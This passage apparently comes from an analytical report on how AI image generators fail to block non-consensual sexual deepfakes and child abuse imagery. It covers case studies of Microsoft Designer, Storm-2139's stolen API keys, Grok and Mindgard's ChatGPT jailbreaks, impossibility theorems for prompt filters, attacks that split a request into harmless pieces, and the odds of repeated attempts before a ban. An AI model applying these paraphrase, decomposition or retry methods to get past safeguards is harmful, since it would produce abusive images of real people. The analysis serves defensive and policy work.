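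These percentages come from few people. In a sample of 7,200, 3.2% is about 230, and that includes people who only shared images or made threats. Chance alone could put the share who were experimenting off by six points or more. Respondents also had a clear reason to choose the most innocent motive offered. Their choice of targets makes the answers look less innocent, since former partners were the most common (16.7%), ahead of current partners (14.4%) and strangers (12.5%).

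People often share the images privately. Jawa Pos' *Deepfake Seksual AI Lebih Banyak Menargetkan Mantan Pasangan, Menurut Riset* reports that group messages accounted for 29.9% of the sharing and text messages for 28.7%. Infobae adds that other images stay in private cloud storage, so counts of public posts include none of these images.

Women were by far the most common targets of the requests observed on X and Hugging Face, but in the survey more men (10.2%) than women (3.8%) said they had been victims. Victims may never learn that an image exists, as the lead researcher, Nicola Henry, points out, and women may be less likely to find out. The survey also counted threats to share an image, which may reach men more often. A survey of victims covers only the abuse they know about, so it cannot replace a count of requests.

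In a second survey, by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 8% of US teenagers said they had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). "AI sexual content" can include invented characters, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.2% for adults.

If many makers really are experimenting or joking, a modest obstacle might stop a good number of them. The Google study reached a similar conclusion about mandatory safeguards, according to Infobae. This would also fit the experiment with Moderator, where most paid volunteers failed to get round the safeguard. Motives are only indirect evidence of this, though. A future survey could ask people what they did after a tool refused them.

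### Images and videos in the abuse figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they found 6,310 images, which Watson describes as about 40% more than in the whole of 2025. This appears to conflict with the 2025 figure, because 6,310 is 21% less than 8,029.

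The two totals count different things because the 2025 figure includes 3,443 videos, according to *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a summary by YJLC, a British legal centre. The remaining 4,586 are images, and 6,310 is 38% more than that. This comparison covers only images, so it does not show whether the number of videos rose or fell.

The combined total also doesn't show how differently images and videos changed in 2025. The total rose by 14% that year, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), so the 2024 total must have been about 7,040. YJLC gives the rise in videos as 26,385%, which implies only 13 in 2024. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,586, while videos rose from 13 to more than 3,000. In six months of 2026, images rose back to about nine-tenths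 of the 2024 total.

These counts cover what analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked and how much time they had. They don't show how many images people made, which tools they used or whether anyone had to bypass a safeguard. Reports from victims are a separate source. Analysts for a helpline that the IWF runs with the children's charity Childline confirmed more faked sexual imagery of under-18s in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). That count includes pictures manipulated without AI, and it can rise because more children hear about the helpline.

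### How methods and pictures circulate

Someone who can't get a picture out of a generator can ask somebody else to make it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes online communities that make sexual images of real people, where some members request pictures or tools, others answer them, and a group the paper calls "genners" share what they have generated. One skilled person can supply many unskilled ones, so a safeguard that stops most individuals may prevent fewer pictures than its success rate suggests. Publicity also brings in newcomers, and activity on technical forums jumped after press coverage of tools such as DeepNude, an early undressing app.

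Users need less skill than they once did. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, reports that earlier communities relied on face-swapping software that took considerable expertise. It also notes that the problem extends far beyond celebrities. Likewise, public figures made up only 6% of Bouchaud's Grok images, and recognisable people only 3.6% of the requests to the Hugging Face decoys.

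Dedicated tools are also easy to find without a forum. 404 Media reports that Chiara Puglielli and Anne Craanen ran plain searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and each returned at least one result that led to such a tool. They also counted 410,592 public mentions of these tools between June 2020 and July 2025, though a mention may be a complaint or a news story rather than a recommendation. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes how operators also recruit users through messaging platforms and affiliate schemes, which reward promotion, and use complex payment arrangements to evade enforcement.

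WIRED reported in December 2025 that Reddit had closed one forum where people shared ways to get around image safeguards. Such a closure makes instructions harder for newcomers to find, but existing members still have the methods and can repost them elsewhere. Finding out whether they did would require counting activity on other forums before and after the closure.

### Do determined users simply move?

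A common objection to stricter safeguards is that determined users will switch to the least guarded tool, and such tools exist. A user can download an open-weight model and adapt it with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes some of the model's weights. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that people can train a LoRA on an ordinary computer with a few pictures, and cites a study that found 35,000 files on public hosting sites that could produce non-consensual images of individuals.

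The clearest evidence of movement is about these models, not their users. Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models evidently stayed in circulation, but the number of uploads doesn't show how many Civitai users moved to Hugging Face or how many pictures they went on to make.

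Grok seems to offer a second example, but the evidence is weaker. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% after xAI added restrictions there in January 2026. The Times found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Most of the 2,000 Grok conversations that AI Forensics examined involved nudity or sexual activity. But AI Forensics and WIRED had reported on explicit images from the website before the restrictions on X began, so users moving from X cannot fully explain such images. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the same people used Grok both on X and on its own app or website.

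The drop on X doesn't measure how much the safeguards prevented either. It is a drop in a share, not in the number of images, and xAI had by then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Verified users made 22% of the images before that change and nearly all of them afterwards. Indicator had also expected the trend to fade.

The surge is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Anyone could already have found an undressing tool with a web search for years, yet millions of sexualised images appeared on X once users could make one just by posting a public reply. Some of these users may have come from other tools, but it is hard to believe that most did. If convenience attracted so many people, removing it should make some of them stop.

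The claim is also impossible to disprove if "determined" means "willing to switch tools", because determined users then move by definition. To test it, researchers would have to identify determined users before the service became stricter, for instance as people who had made at least ten prohibited requests in the previous month, and then find out what they did afterwards.

For a whole service, displacement could be measured as

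D = extra misuse elsewhere / misuse prevented at the stricter service

with both quantities compared with what would have happened without the change. Suppose that a service would have received 1,000 abusive requests a day but now receives 200, so its new safeguard has prevented 800. Over the same period, other tools go from 500 a day to 700. A simple comparison gives 200/800, or 25%. But if growing popularity would have brought the other tools to 600 anyway, only 100 requests are extra, and displacement is 12.5%.

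Estimating what would have happened is the hard part. If a company tightened its safeguards in some countries before others, researchers could compare traffic to undressing sites between the two groups. They would need to count people as well as images, because a few people who move may produce many images. They would also need to record how explicit the images were, since a user who stops making bikini pictures on X and makes pornographic ones elsewhere is producing something worse. Models running on home computers leave no traffic to count, so researchers would have to rely on download counts and anonymous surveys.

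## Four cases: what happened after a safeguard failed

Four public cases from 2024 to 2026 have known dates for the failure, the company's response and at least some of what came next. Readers can compare how quickly each company acted, who pushed it to act, and whether it addressed a single wording or the weakness behind it. Counts of requests and images measure the amount of misuse, but they seldom include the history of a single safeguard from failure to repair.

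### Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, Microsoft's free image generator, Designer, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. That month, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. *Microsoft Designer*, a page in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the case to 24 January and reports that the images had more than 45 million views before they came down.

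404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traces the images to the message board 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people were using Designer to make pictures of celebrities. This doesn't prove every image came from Designer. An earlier 404 Media article, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, only linked the Telegram group to at least one Microsoft tool. Microsoft said on 26 January that it was investigating.

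The pictures clearly broke Microsoft's services agreement, which already forbade using the company's services to make nudity or pornography, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*. Users had also found wordings that got around Designer's keyword block. This was therefore a jailbreak in the strict sense, and Microsoft had to fix the filter rather than change its rules.

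By 29 January, five days after the date in the incident record, Microsoft had strengthened its filtering of text prompts, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* says 404 Media found that the wordings that had bypassed the keyword block no longer worked. But the Telegram channels stayed open, and their members were looking for other AI services to exploit.

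Retesting a repaired filter with the old prompts is the easiest test for it to pass, because adding those prompts to a blocklist would be enough. According to Neowin, a Microsoft employee who had already criticised Designer publicly supplied more evidence later in 2024 that its safeguards failed, and Microsoft blocked some more prompts a few days afterwards. The two rounds of blocking suggest that Microsoft was blocking prompts as it learned of them, though it may also have made deeper, unannounced changes.

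Changes to Designer could not remove the pictures already on X, which blocked searches for Swift's name on 27 January and restored them two days later. They also could not affect other companies' products. In August 2025, xAI's generator Grok Imagine produced explicit images and videos of Swift for a journalist at The Verge from an otherwise innocuous prompt.

### Storm-2139: stolen accounts and a lawsuit

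Businesses can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Each customer has an API key, a string of characters that its software sends with every request to prove it has access. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A group had collected the keys from public websites where customers had left them exposed.

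Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the software, the providers adapted and supplied it, often for payment, and the users made the pictures, many of which were sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) puts the total at "thousands of harmful images". These are Microsoft's allegations as plaintiff, not court findings.

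The complaint also describes the service's safeguards. Classifiers check prompts and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a monitoring system checks each customer's pattern of use for signs of abuse. A stolen key undermines the monitoring in particular, because the suspicious requests appear under an innocent company's name and suspending the account would harm that company. Microsoft also lets approved customers loosen the filters, so a thief who stole a key from one of them could, in principle, face weaker filters.

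Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, says in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company revoked the group's access when it discovered the abuse, strengthened its safeguards and then sued. Microsoft filed the suit against ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a judge authorised the company to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft announced the case on 10 January 2025. On 27 February, 70 days after suing, it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

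After the seizure, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. Others apparently wrote to those lawyers to accuse fellow members. Microsoft regards this reaction as a sign that legal action deters. The reaction shows that members were worried, but not that they stopped. Neither of the company's posts gives the number of prohibited images before and after the seizure.

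The lawsuit may also have reached only a small part of the market. An anonymous sender claimed in an email to the lawyers that a single relay server had more than 3,500 users. The sender may have been a rival with reason to exaggerate, but even a tenth of that number would far exceed the ten original defendants. Three of the seven users in the amended complaint did not appear to have made anything prohibited. They may have just wanted an expensive service for little or nothing. If so, better image filters would not remove the demand for stolen keys.

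A company can sue this way only when attackers break into something. Microsoft sued under laws on computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, which protect its computers and its brand. Such a case would be much harder to bring against a customer who typed a clever prompt into his own account. The people shown in the pictures were not parties to the suit.

### Grok: weak rules and evaded filters

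Public reports that Grok would undress women in photographs appeared in May 2025, seven months before the surge on X that produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX) restricted the feature in steps during early 2026.

| Date | Change | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X stopped making images for people without a paid subscription | Anyone could use X's own "Edit image" feature, or Grok's website and app |
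| 14 January | xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users, and users of the website and app, could still do it |
| By 19 March | The website and app limited image generation to subscribers | Subscribers could still generate images |

The first and third changes restricted who could make images without restricting which images Grok would make. A subscription requirement deters casual users and gives a company a payment record, but it does not make a filter better at detecting abusive requests. Only the change of 14 January addressed a whole class of images, and at first users could still make them in several ways.

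Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January for 22 days, Malaysia on 11 January for 12 days, and the Philippines on 16 January for 5 days. Malaysia restored access after X announced new safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Yet on 26 January, three days after Malaysia lifted its block, CBS News reported that Grok would still undress people without their consent. Companies can set different limits in different countries, so Grok may have behaved differently in Malaysia, but the report shows that an announcement of safety measures is weak evidence that they work.

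Regulators and courts also applied pressure. Britain's communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Union on 26 January. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. By 3 March, Irish police had 244 investigations open, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Those suing xAI include three teenagers from Tennessee, the city of Baltimore, the British member of parliament Jess Asato, and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. In May, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

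Several outside tests found that the restrictions reduced the problem but did not end it. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%) and, in a second round, 29 of 43 (67%), even when reporters told it that the person had not agreed. With so few prompts, the difference between the rounds could be due to chance. Malwarebytes gives no dates for the rounds, so the results can't be tied to a particular restriction.

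NBC reported in April that such images were still appearing, and WIRED reported the same in June. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women who had not agreed to them, including celebrities and a member of the US Congress. The companies did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material it had found disappeared soon afterwards. Grok keeps images private by default, so nobody outside the company could tell how many similar ones remained.

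WIRED also tried the prompts on other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Google's Gemini rejected one request but made a picture for another. Researchers told WIRED that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about them. These complaints are reasonable evidence that the filters block some prohibited images.

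Weak rules allowed some of Grok's output, and users obtained some by evading its filters. These problems need different remedies. Many of the bikini pictures of December 2025 arguably broke no xAI rule, so a better filter would not have helped until the company changed its rules. Its terms of service still warn that Grok may produce "sexual situations", and Musk has defended upper-body nudity of imaginary adults as equivalent to what R-rated films show, so a nude picture of an invented woman may be what xAI intends Grok to make.

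WIRED also found sexualised images of celebrities. By April, X's safety team had stated that it prohibited non-consensual explicit deepfakes and the use of its tools to undress real people, so explicit images of real women after that date suggest that X failed to enforce its rule. IBTimes UK reports that users often avoided explicit words and described what they wanted indirectly, which exploits the same weakness as fluent paraphrase did in laboratory tests. It does not separate the prompts that produced real women from those that produced invented ones, so the share of the celebrity images that came from evasion is unknown.

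### ChatGPT and Mindgard

OpenAI's rules were stricter, but the security firm Mindgard got around the company's safeguards twice in 2026. In February, Mindgard published a method for getting ChatGPT to make nude images and put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed the prompt slightly and still got images it considered worrying, according to Malwarebytes.

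In May, Mindgard reported a second finding to OpenAI, the harmless-looking prompt mentioned earlier. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI blocked the prompt and, after the BBC asked about it, announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but small changes to the wording defeated both measures. Mindgard also told journalists that another method still produced the nude deepfakes that OpenAI said it had dealt with after the February report.

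TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), dated 19 June, already mentions the new safeguards. The announced repair therefore came 19 to 49 days after Mindgard's report, depending on which day in May Mindgard sent it. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not responded by 22 June, when Mindgard published its findings, and answered the BBC only afterwards. The TechCentral.ie article's earlier date makes this order unlikely, unless Malwarebytes meant that OpenAI had sent Mindgard no substantive reply.

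The prompt did not name the violent or sexual content that appeared in the pictures, so the output filter was the main safeguard against them, and it evidently let them through. Blocking that prompt, or even a family of similar prompts, does not fix the output filter. OpenAI may have improved the filter as well, but its public statement mentions only prompts.

In July, Mindgard told the news site Axios that the same approach worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that the company supplied a video of it working, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. This is plausible, because a prompt that works on one attempt in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The claim is therefore hard to refute without knowing how often the prompt worked for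 Mindgard. A count such as "4 of 60 attempts" would have been far more informative than a video. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial reason to publicise successes.

The finding is also weaker evidence of a failed safeguard for Grok than for ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules prohibit erotica, as well as extreme gore outside contexts such as news or art. SpaceXAI's terms warn users that some inputs may lead to sexual or violent output. A nude picture of an invented woman may not break Grok's rules, although a user who didn't ask for one has good reason to object. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that people could adapt the technique to use a real person's likeness, which would break both companies' rules.

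### How the repairs compare

| Case | Time to repair | What the repair covered | Who forced it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | At most five days after the images spread | Known wordings, as far as outsiders could tell | Journalists | More evidence of failure, and more blocked prompts |
| Storm-2139 | Access revoked on discovery, according to Microsoft; lawsuit after about five months | Accounts, a website and named people | Microsoft itself | Infighting; no published count of images |
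| Grok | About two weeks after the surge began, but eight months after the first reports | First access, then a class of picture on some routes | Users' targets, journalists and governments | Fewer undressed real people on X, but new finds in April and June |
| ChatGPT, May report | 19 to 49 days | One wording, then a "type of prompt" | Mindgard and the BBC | Small changes still worked |

Outsiders forced the repair in three of the four cases. Mindgard's experience suggests that publicity mattered as much as information, since OpenAI had the details in May but announced new safeguards only after a broadcaster asked. Microsoft needed no outside pressure to act on the stolen keys, because it had paying customers to protect and every fraudulent request used computing power that somebody had to pay for.

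The fastest repair was also among the narrowest. A company can add words to a blocklist in hours, but to ban editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, it must decide which harmless edits to lose. A sensible response would combine a quick block to stop the immediate spread with a slower repair of the layer that failed. The company could then test the slower repair with new paraphrases and through every app, website and developer interface that offers the same model. Grok's safeguards fell short on this last point in January, when a limit on its replies did not apply to the editing button on the same social network.

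All three repairs that outsiders could check had gaps, but they are weak evidence of how often repairs fail. Suppose companies fix 100 weaknesses in a year and 90 of the repairs hold. Journalists would have no reason to return to those 90, many of which they never covered, but they would hear about some of the ten that failed. Nearly every case with a long public record would therefore involve a failed repair. The record also omits weaknesses known only to the people who use them, who have good reason to keep quiet. Fame distorts it further, since few targets are prominent enough to get a generator changed within a week, as Taylor Swift was.

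Developers could correct part of this bias without publishing any prompts. For each reported weakness, they could give the date of the report, the layer that failed, the date of the repair and the result of a retest three months later. Readers would then see the repairs that held as well as those that failed.

### What the law now requires

None of the companies in these cases was entirely free to decide how fast to act, but most of the relevant law covered the spread of images rather than the tools that made them. On 19 May 2025, the US Take It Down Act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The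 Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and the Act itself gives victims no right to sue.

The Act would now require X to take down images like those of Swift within 48 hours of a request, which is a long time for pictures that can attract tens of millions of views. It does not require Designer or ChatGPT to refuse to make them. The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so most of the bikini pictures that Grok made would fall outside it. It is less clear whether the removal duty covers what WIRED found on Grok's own website, because the duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and a chatbot with public links to its output may or may not count as one.

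The European Union has gone further by amending its AI Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Fines for practices that the Act prohibits can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans fairly clearly prevent developers from choosing weak rules that allow such images, but they are harder to apply when users evade a filter. Every commercial generator that White Circle attacked with RISE produced some prohibited images, so regulators will have to decide how much prevention is enough.

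Other countries are extending their laws to cover the person who makes the image. In January 2026, the British government said it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent, and that it planned to ban undressing apps. In Canada, members of parliament amended a criminal-law bill in the spring to include "nearly nude" AI-generated images, which would cover much of what Grok produced. They voted down a proposal that would also have covered humiliating images, such as ones that add blood or bruises.

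In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that xAI had broken the country's existing privacy law by launching the image tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset". xAI told the Commissioner that it had since blocked requests to alter clothing in photographs and added checks for abusive images on social networks. The Commissioner replied that the company had not yet shown that these measures worked. To show this, xAI would have to run the same requests with the new safeguards on and off, include paraphrases it had not used to build them, and have someone else count the results.

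## Why filters stay incomplete: theorems, costs and incentives

No safeguard described so far has stopped every attack. Researchers have attributed this to mathematical limits, the meaning of pictures and attackers' persistence, and developers' business interests offer another explanation. The remedy depends on the cause. If a mathematical limit is to blame, the next filter will fail too, but a company that finds strict filters too expensive may adopt them if the law changes its financial incentives.

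### What the impossibility theorem proves

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a mathematical argument that chatbots with filters "can never be completely safe". A theorem by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, supports a narrower claim about language models. Suppose that a program G writes harmless prompts and can produce a great many different ones. Then there exist a language model M′ and a second program G′, about as fast as G, with two properties:

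- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output;
- no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one such model exists. This rules out a general method for building a fast prompt filter that works no matter which model it protects, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT or any commercial image generator is such a model.

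The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, which dates from 1996, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The sender then picks a number r and locks the message with a key computed from

r^(2^t) mod n

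where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in a row. Cryptographers believe that sharing the work among many computers doesn't speed this up. The sender has a shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the receiver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77, and gets 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and directly computes 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long because small numbers like 77 are easy to factor.

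The locked message must also look like an ordinary prompt. A language model writes by choosing each word at random from the likely ones, and G′ replaces the random numbers behind those choices with the digits of the puzzle. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, a 0 might give "cat" and a 1 "dog". Because the digits look random, the prompt looks like one that G might have written. M′ recovers the puzzle's digits from the words, spends the time needed to solve it and obeys the instruction inside. A filter with much less time can't even detect that there is an instruction. G must be able to write many different prompts because a choice among only a few can't encode all the digits.

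### The objection that nobody writes such prompts

The people who asked Grok to undress strangers did not hide their requests in cryptographic puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior may be contrived. An image generator is even less likely than a chatbot to solve such a puzzle. A diffusion model runs a limited number of denoising steps, and nothing in its training would teach it to recover hidden digits and square a huge number repeatedly. The prompt would also be very long, because the puzzle contains two numbers about the size of n, which is commonly 2,048 bits in cryptography. At five random bits per word, those two numbers alone would need about 800 words.

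Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that had seemed purely theoretical. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) draws on the theorem to attack prompt filters already in use. The weakness may therefore matter for chatbots, but neither example shows that it explains how people get prohibited pictures today.

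For developers, the most useful part of the theorem is its condition that the filter is much faster than the model. Companies want fast filters because every request passes through them. Fluent paraphrases exploit a similar gap between filter and model without cryptography, because a small text classifier can miss a roundabout description that the generator still draws. A developer can narrow the gap by using a large model as the filter, but this costs more and takes longer.

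Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would need a safeguard of its own, and that a developer who trusted the filter could use it instead of the model. The second objection is weaker for image generators, because a vision-language model can judge a picture without being able to draw one.

Other versions of the theorem cover far more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. These versions might apply to a model that somebody has sabotaged, but not to a company trying to stop its own customers from jailbreaking its model.

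### Output filters and rewritten prompts

Output filters have more information because they can examine the result as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can also fail, even with more computing time than the model had. In their proof, a model's outputs look just like those of a safe model, and the harm appears only when they reach the outside world. They illustrate hard-to-spot harm with a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A rough equivalent for images would be a medical diagram with a small but dangerous error.

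Ball and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognise, because an output filter is then trivial to build. Yet Xie and colleagues got nude and sexual content past classifiers by changing only the harmless parts of the picture. The theorem concerns hidden harm, so it can't explain those misses. They look more like gaps in training, which developers can reduce.

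Another result concerns filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, as Microsoft's hosted DALL-E 3 does by default. The result relies on watermarks, hidden patterns in generated text that remain detectable after some editing. If a watermark survives a certain kind of edit, a hidden instruction can survive it too. The result covers only edits that a watermark can survive, so it may not apply to a rewriter that changes nearly every word.

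Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model and cannot come from filters around it. Refusals and concept erasure both put some judgement inside the image-generating system, but attackers have got around both, so building judgement in may be necessary for some models but isn't enough.

### Permitted pieces and a prohibited whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make an argument that doesn't depend on an unusual model. They describe a prohibited work w as

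w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the plan for putting the pieces together. A user can request each piece in a separate conversation and assemble them at home. Someone who wants a fake photograph of a politician in prison could ask for an empty cell and paste in a press photograph. No filter can prevent this by refusing the pieces, because prohibited works consist of the same pieces as permitted ones.

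In the earlier example of the forbidden snowman, the service assembled the pieces itself, so an output filter could examine the finished picture. Here the finished picture never passes through the service. Checking the whole conversation doesn't help either, because no single conversation contains the plan.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has a practical limit, because the user has to know the plan and what to ask for. Someone who gets a forbidden text out of a chatbot one letter at a time must already know the text, so the chatbot has added nothing. Similarly, the more of a picture someone assembles in a photo editor, the less the generator has contributed. The argument therefore shows that a filter can't stop a skilled person from making the picture, but the filter may still hinder everyone else.

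Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much a model contributes. They compared an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question before and after consulting the model:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold, because after the second rise the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

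In one experiment, a small language model broke questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into innocent-looking ones, put them to a larger model behind a filter, and combined the answers. On biology, this leaked about twice as much information as a conventional jailbreak, scoring 0.95 against 0.43 with one small model and 0.59 against 0.28 with another. On chemistry, the advantage was statistically clear for only one of the two small models.

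The filter also rarely flagged the attacks. With the small model that triggered fewer flags, it raised an average of 0.03 flags per biology attack, or about one flag in 33 attacks, although an attack typically took six questions. The test used multiple-choice questions about facts, so the scores don't show how often the method would work for pictures. The low number of flags still matters for any service that relies on flags to find and ban abusive users.

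Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues also argue that no output filter can reliably classify disguised content. A user can ask for a forbidden text in encoded form and decode it later. If the filter has no information about which encodings the user can decode, any permitted output might be a forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent rule has to forbid everything or nothing. The argument applies only to models that can encode their output exactly. A diffusion model can't scramble its own picture precisely enough for someone to restore it, but a chatbot that runs code on its pictures might be able to. A developer could address that case by checking the picture before the code runs.

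### Consent, identity and purpose

More computing time can't recover information that a picture doesn't contain. Suppose a service receives two requests to put the woman in a photograph into a bikini, one from the woman herself and one from a stranger. If the photograph and the wording are the same, a filter that examines only these must allow both requests with the same probability, a. It then misses the abusive request with probability a and wrongly blocks the legitimate one with probability 1 − a, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

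Only outside information, such as a verified record of consent or the account's history, can lower both. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this kind of approach in their 2023 paper, borrowing access control and user monitoring from computer security. For example, an image service could reserve some edits for users who have shown that they are the person in the photograph.

A company can also replace the rule it cares about with one that a filter can check. For example, banning all edits that put real people into revealing clothing removes the need to determine consent, but it also prevents adult-content creators and others from making such pictures of themselves.

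Vague definitions also make progress hard to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare jailbreak research with older research on image classifiers. The older research asked whether a barely visible change to a picture would make a classifier mislabel it, a question with a definite answer. Jailbreak researchers ask whether an output is "harmful", a word with no formal definition, and they allow any input as an attack. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe pictures of violent scenes in which a red liquid looks like blood but the surrounding objects suggest something innocent. Whether such a picture counts as a violation depends on the company's rules and on who is judging.

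Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on classifiers, because a classifier has to label images correctly, whereas a safe model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues doubt that this is easy, because the same forbidden knowledge can take many forms. The idea that some outputs are unacceptable in every context applies best to sexual images of children. Nobody can consent to these on a child's behalf, so the filter doesn't need to determine consent, though it still has to judge age. Missing context therefore explains a good deal about why filters fail on bikini edits and fake news photographs, but much less about why they fail in this most serious category.

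### Repeated attempts and bans

With their best strategies, Kharlapenko and colleagues got nudity from GPT-Image-2 with 3.27% of their prompts. If each prompt had that chance independently of the others, 21 prompts would give an even chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.0327)^21 ≈ 0.50

The researchers generated three pictures per prompt, so 21 prompts means 63 pictures. The likely range for the rate is roughly 2% to 5%, which implies 35 prompts at the low end and 14 at the high end. These figures assume that the attacker already has good strategies. While the researchers were still searching for such strategies, the rate was 1.52%, which implies 46 prompts.

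A company can stop the attempts by banning the account. Let p be the chance that a prompt succeeds, and suppose that each failure leads to a ban with probability b. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes a ban and is back at the start. The chance A of succeeding before a ban is therefore

A = p + (1 − p)(1 − b)A

which gives

A = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

The table uses p = 3.27% and invented values of b, so its figures are only illustrative. The last column adds an honest user who sends 200 requests. The filter wrongly blocks 1% of them on average, and each wrongful block leads to a ban with the same probability b.

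| Chance that a failure leads to a ban | Attacker succeeds before a ban | Average accounts needed for one success | Honest user banned within 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 1.3 | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 16 | 63% |

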